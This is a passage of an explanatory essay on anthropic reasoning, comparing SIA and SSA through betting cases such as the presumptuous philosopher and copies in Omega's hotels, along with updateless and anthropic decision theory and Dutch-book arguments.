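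Carlsmith thinks the philosopher's conclusion may be what he calls a "good bullet", one that is unpleasant to accept but less bad than the theories people invent to avoid it. He does not go as far as saying that we should accept it, partly because SIA handles infinite populations so badly. Suppose God has a button that creates infinitely many copies of you. He tosses a coin and presses the button once on heads and twice on tails. There are infinitely many copies of you either way, and it is unclear whether SIA should favour heads or tails.

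Carlsmith also doubts that a better theory will separate the coin cases from the cosmological one. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a coin decides whether someone wakes once or twice, with no memory of any earlier waking. If the extra waking makes tails more probable, a million extra wakings should make it more probable still, and this looks very much like the philosopher's argument. He allows that it might matter whether the prior comes from a physical chance or from scientific evidence. Someone who relies on that difference still has to decide how to treat the digit of pi, where the friend's prior of 1/2 comes from neither.

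## What bets between copies can settle

One commenter on PlaidX's story warned the friend to think harder before betting real money. The bet would make sense only if the friend had a good reason to value the outcome for the one copy in the small hotel as highly as the outcome for the million in the big one. Such a reason is hard to find when both hotels exist. It is easier to find in the one-hotel case, where the single copy and the million never exist together.

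Suppose every friend who wakes up in the one-hotel case can buy the $1 ticket that pays $10 in the small hotel. As before, the copies all make the same choice. If they buy, the one friend gains $9 if the hotel is small, and a million friends lose $1 each if it is big.

Total accounting adds up the winnings of all the copies in each possible world and weights each sum by the chance of that world:

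½(9) − ½(1,000,000) = −$499,995.50

At a price of p dollars, the policy breaks even when 10 − p = 1,000,000p, so p is 10/1,000,001, or about a thousandth of a cent, as in the two-hotel case. Someone who follows SIA and thinks only about their own ticket would pay the same, because SIA gives the small hotel a credence of 1/1,000,001.

Average accounting uses the average winnings per copy in each world instead:

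½(9) − ½(1) = +$4

The break-even price is now $5, which is what someone with SSA's credence of 1/2 would pay for a single ticket.

The only probability in both calculations is the coin's chance of 1/2, which supporters of SIA and SSA both accept, so neither calculation uses a self-locating credence. A friend may therefore think the two hotels are equally likely and still refuse the ticket, because a mistake would cost a million people a dollar each.

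In the two-hotel case, the copies are sure to lose money as a group, so the ticket is a bad buy under both accountings: dividing the group's loss by a fixed number of copies still leaves a loss. The two accountings can differ only if the number of copies varies between possible worlds. This is why the ticket counts against the friend in PlaidX's original story but can't settle whether SSA or SIA is right when Omega builds only one hotel.

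Changing who may bet doesn't help. Suppose Omega sells the ticket to only one friend in the big hotel, chosen at random. The break-even price rises to $5 under total accounting and to almost $10 under average accounting, because average accounting spreads the one loss over a million people. But being offered a ticket is now evidence for the small hotel, so the credences that SIA and SSA recommend rise to match the new prices.

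### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) generalizes this kind of calculation. Under UDT, you choose the policy that is best according to your prior, without first updating on your own existence or situation. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT on LessWrong, applied it to Bostrom's philosopher in 2009. In his version, the physicists' experiment costs one dollar. If they skip it and assume T2, they will later build a power plant based on T2, and it will blow up and kill someone if T1 is true.

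Someone who follows UDT gives each theory a probability of 1/2 and never raises T2's on the grounds that they exist. But about a trillion times as many people face the same choice under T2, so their decision procedure runs about a trillion times as often. Skipping the experiment therefore saves a trillion people a dollar each under T2 for every person it kills under T1. Dai compared this to a dilemma familiar on LessWrong, whether to let one person be tortured or a vast number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. He concluded that UDT converts anthropic problems into ethical ones. He had no settled answer to the ethical problem, and had argued at different times for giving some individuals less weight and for treating the choice of prior as more or less arbitrary.

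One commenter replied that only one of the theories is true, and that they cared only about whichever world was real. They would pay the dollar for the experiment, and took this as a sign that they implicitly rejected SIA. Dai answered with Counterfactual Mugging, in which Omega tosses a coin. If it lands one way, she asks you for $100. If it lands the other way, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicted that you would have paid the $100 when asked. Someone who expects such offers would want their future self to care about the outcome that didn't happen.

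Dai's answer is strongest for people who could have made plans before the toss, as PlaidX's friend could but the physicists could not. But the commenter's preference needs more than concern for the real world, because they don't know which world is real. If T2 is true, a trillion real people each save a dollar for every person who would have died under T1. To pay for the experiment anyway, the commenter must think that even a trillion such savings together aren't worth the risk of a death, which is a view about ethics, as Dai said it would be.

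### Armstrong's theory

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, leaves self-locating probabilities out altogether. He called anthropic decision theory (ADT) "basically a piece of UDT applied to anthropic problems" in *Publication of "Anthropic Decision Theory"*, and added that it generally needs fewer and more natural assumptions. It rests on three principles:

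- **Anthropic diachronic consistency:** you can commit yourself to a later decision, unless your later self has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences.
- **Irrelevant outside details:** the history of a problem makes no difference if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same.
- **Irrelevant inside details:** agents should decide alike in two problems with the same setup, the same possible joint decisions and the same payoffs for each agent.

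Suppose the friend learns of Omega's plan during the walk, before the coin toss. If the friend cares about the total winnings of all the copies, they will want every copy to refuse the ticket at any price above $10/1,000,001. To be consistent, the copies should then refuse. The physicists can't make a commitment before they exist, but if outside details are irrelevant, they should answer as if they could. Selfish copies are a harder case. Each wants the money for itself, so their preferences differ even though they would describe them in the same words, and Armstrong needs the principle about inside details to decide what they should do.

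ADT also needs an account of how one copy's choice relates to another's. Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach, such as "we will both choose the same". A linking is self-confirming if it is true whenever the agents believe it. Identical copies choose alike even if they believe that they will choose differently, so only the belief that they will choose alike is self-confirming. An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, then maximises expected utility given the linking and the non-anthropic probabilities of the possible worlds.

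Armstrong assumes that the smaller universe in the presumptuous philosopher problem contains one such philosopher and the larger one a trillion trillion. A total utilitarian philosopher, who wants the greatest total wellbeing, will accept odds of a trillion trillion to one on the larger universe, because all his counterparts there win or lose with him. An average utilitarian will bet at even odds. According to Armstrong, a selfish philosopher will too, because a win benefits him only once in either universe.

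Armstrong thinks this removes the paradox, because the total utilitarian's bet is no stranger than any other gamble on a small chance of an enormous gain. This account explains why someone might bet like the philosopher without sharing his beliefs. But Bostrom's philosopher also tells the physicists that T2 is almost certainly true, and ADT doesn't settle whether he is right.

The average utilitarian's verdict also depends on whom the average includes. If the friend in the one-hotel case averages over eight billion people outside the hotel as well as the copies, the population is nearly the same whichever hotel Omega builds. The break-even price then falls from $5 to about a thousandth of a cent, which is almost exactly the total utilitarian's price. Armstrong compares this to the reference class problem in SSA, where enlarging the class can also bring the answer closer to SIA's.

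Armstrong takes the presumptuous philosopher from Bostrom. Before his paper, he had applied ADT to the philosopher in a 2011 post, *Anthropic Decision Theory VI*. Neither the paper nor the post mentions PlaidX, so ADT and the hotel story are linked only by subject matter.

### What should a selfish copy pay?

Armstrong's verdict on selfish agents has drawn the most criticism. He first argued for it in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011), using the version of Bostrom's Incubator that creates one person on heads and two on tails. Each person can buy a coupon that pays £1 on tails. At a price of £x, a selfish buyer loses x on heads and gains 1 − x on tails, whatever any other copy does. An average utilitarian has the same payoffs, so Armstrong concluded that both should pay up to 50p. A total utilitarian counts the gain on tails twice and should pay up to two-thirds of a pound.

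In *Anthropics*, a LessWrong discussion, a participant objected that the even odds assume the philosopher exists in both universes. Most philosophers in the larger universe have no counterpart in the smaller one, so if the universe were small, they wouldn't exist to lose the bet. The objector imagined a button that does nothing in the small universe but, in the large one, kills everyone who wouldn't have existed in the small one. You couldn't be sure it was safe to press.

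The LessWrong user Beluga, in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, supported a similar objection with gnomes. Before the Incubator tosses its coin, each of its two cells contains a gnome, who will adopt the goals of any human who appears there. From a gnome's point of view, there is a 1/4 chance that the coin lands heads and nobody appears, a 1/4 chance that it lands heads and somebody does, and a 1/2 chance of tails, when somebody always appears. Advising a selfish human to buy the coupon is therefore worth

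¼(0) + ¼(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − ¾x

which is positive up to a price of two-thirds of a pound. The gnome exists however the coin lands, so this is ordinary probability, and Beluga saw no reason for the human to ignore the advice.

In the discussion that followed, Armstrong began to suspect that the disagreement was about personal identity. His 2017 paper distinguishes two kinds of selfishness. A physically selfish person cares only about the particular individual they are, and gives no value to what happens in a world where that individual doesn't exist. They should pay two-thirds of a pound, as Beluga argued. A psychologically selfish person also identifies with whoever would exist on heads, since that person would be psychologically identical to them, and should pay only 50p. In the one-hotel case, the friend should pay a thousandth of a cent for the ticket if physically selfish and $5 if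 psychologically selfish.

This answers the objection, but Armstrong still says in the paper that a selfish philosopher will bet at even odds. By his own classification, that is true only of a psychologically selfish philosopher. A physically selfish one should accept the same trillion trillion to one odds as the total utilitarian.

Dai had another objection to the 2011 argument. An experimenter tosses a coin, tells 99 people how it landed and tells one person the opposite. If you hear "heads", it seems you should pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Armstrong got this answer by averaging over all hundred people. Dai replied that a selfish person should average only over the people they might be, who are those who heard "heads". If the ticket's price is x dollars, those people gain an average of 1 − x if the coin landed heads and lose x if it landed tails, so they should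 pay at most 50 cents, the same as if they had heard nothing. Armstrong tentatively answered that they must also allow for how much likelier people are to hear "heads" when the coin lands heads. That is easy to do here because all hundred people exist either way, but in the one-hotel case the two sides disagree about whether to make this kind of correction.

Another critic on LessWrong argued that ADT's "selfish" and "altruistic" are only names for ways of combining people's payoffs. The critic described two versions of the Incubator, both with a fair coin. In the first, you have a 1/3 chance of being each of the three possible people. In the second, you have a 1/2 chance of being the person on heads and a 1/4 chance of being each person on tails. If a bet on tails pays one candy bar, someone who wants candy for themselves should pay two-thirds of a bar in the first version and half a bar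 in the second. The critic said that ADT would recommend half a bar in both, because it uses only the coin's probabilities. Armstrong replied that his labels describe real preferences, and that the critic had supplied self-locating probabilities without saying what facts or theory they came from. The critic's example works only if there is a correct self-locating probability, which Armstrong doubts.

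### From bets back to beliefs

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person's credences lead them to accept, even though the bets together are sure to lose them money. Avoiding Dutch books is a standard reason for thinking that credences should obey the laws of probability. But Armstrong argues that we can't use Dutch books to choose between SIA and SSA without assuming something about how much the copies value each other. He takes this as strong evidence that probability is the wrong tool for anthropic problems.

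*Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* contains an attempted Dutch book of this kind. Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to copy you, and you give each outcome a credence of 1/2, as SSA recommends. She then offers three deals in chocolate bars:

1. You gain 2 bars if she didn't copy you, but both copies lose 1.9 if she did.
2. If there are two copies, the one she is going to shoot gains 1 bar and the other loses 0.5.
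3. After the shooting, you lose 2 bars if she didn't copy you, but the surviving copy gains 2.1 if she did.

If you accept all three deals and Omega didn't copy you, you break even. If she did, the copy who dies loses 0.9 bars of chocolate and the survivor loses 0.3. But the last deal is attractive only if your credence that she didn't copy you is still 1/2 after the shooting. One commenter replied that surviving is evidence that she didn't, which should raise your credence to 2/3, and then you would refuse the deal. Another asked why you should care about chocolate that goes to other copies in other possible worlds.

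Bets also depend on your decision theory. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what your choice causes, while evidential decision theory (EDT) also counts what it indicates, such as that all your copies are making the same choice. If the friend in the one-hotel case wants the greatest total winnings, the highest price they will pay for the ticket is:

| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| **SSA** | $5 | $10/1,000,001 |
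| **SIA** | $10/1,000,001 | $10/1,000,000,000,001 |

A friend who follows SSA and EDT bets exactly like one who follows SIA and CDT, and both bet at the price that is best in advance, so we can't tell from their bets which credence they have. A friend who follows SIA and EDT counts the million copies twice, once in the credence and again in the number of tickets.

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2017) gives a small example of this double counting. Sleeping Beauty wakes once on heads and twice on tails. Choosing Left pays 5 on heads, and choosing Right pays 2 at each waking on tails. In advance, Left has the higher expected payoff, 2.5 against 2. But if she follows EDT and gives heads a credence of 1/3, she values Left at 5/3 and Right at 8/3, so she chooses Right.

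EDT doesn't always protect someone whose credence in heads is 1/2, either. Conitzer points out that their choice in one situation can also be evidence about their choices in other, very similar situations, which can lead them to choose badly. Later work therefore examines beliefs and decision theories in pairs. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which a player can forget what has already happened. It pairs EDT with a generalised form of "double halving", which keeps heads at 1/2 even after Beauty learns that it is Monday, and CDT with a generalised form of the 1/3 answer. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) cites Oesterheld and Conitzer among those who have investigated which pairs avoid Dutch books. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether a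 change in self-locating beliefs could lead CDT to choose the policy that is best when judged in advance.

Carlsmith is wary of choosing beliefs for the sake of the bets they lead to. If you want to bet a certain way, he says, you can just bet that way. Someone might be 50% confident of heads but demand better odds because a copy they care about would share the loss, and then step out of the room still expecting heads as much as tails. When he wonders whether there is a multiverse, he wants to know what is true, not which possibility would give his choices the highest stakes. He answers "Maybe, maybe" to the reply that expecting something is a small bet, because each copy feels a little pleasure or pain on finding out, and you may care about your copies' feelings as well as your own.
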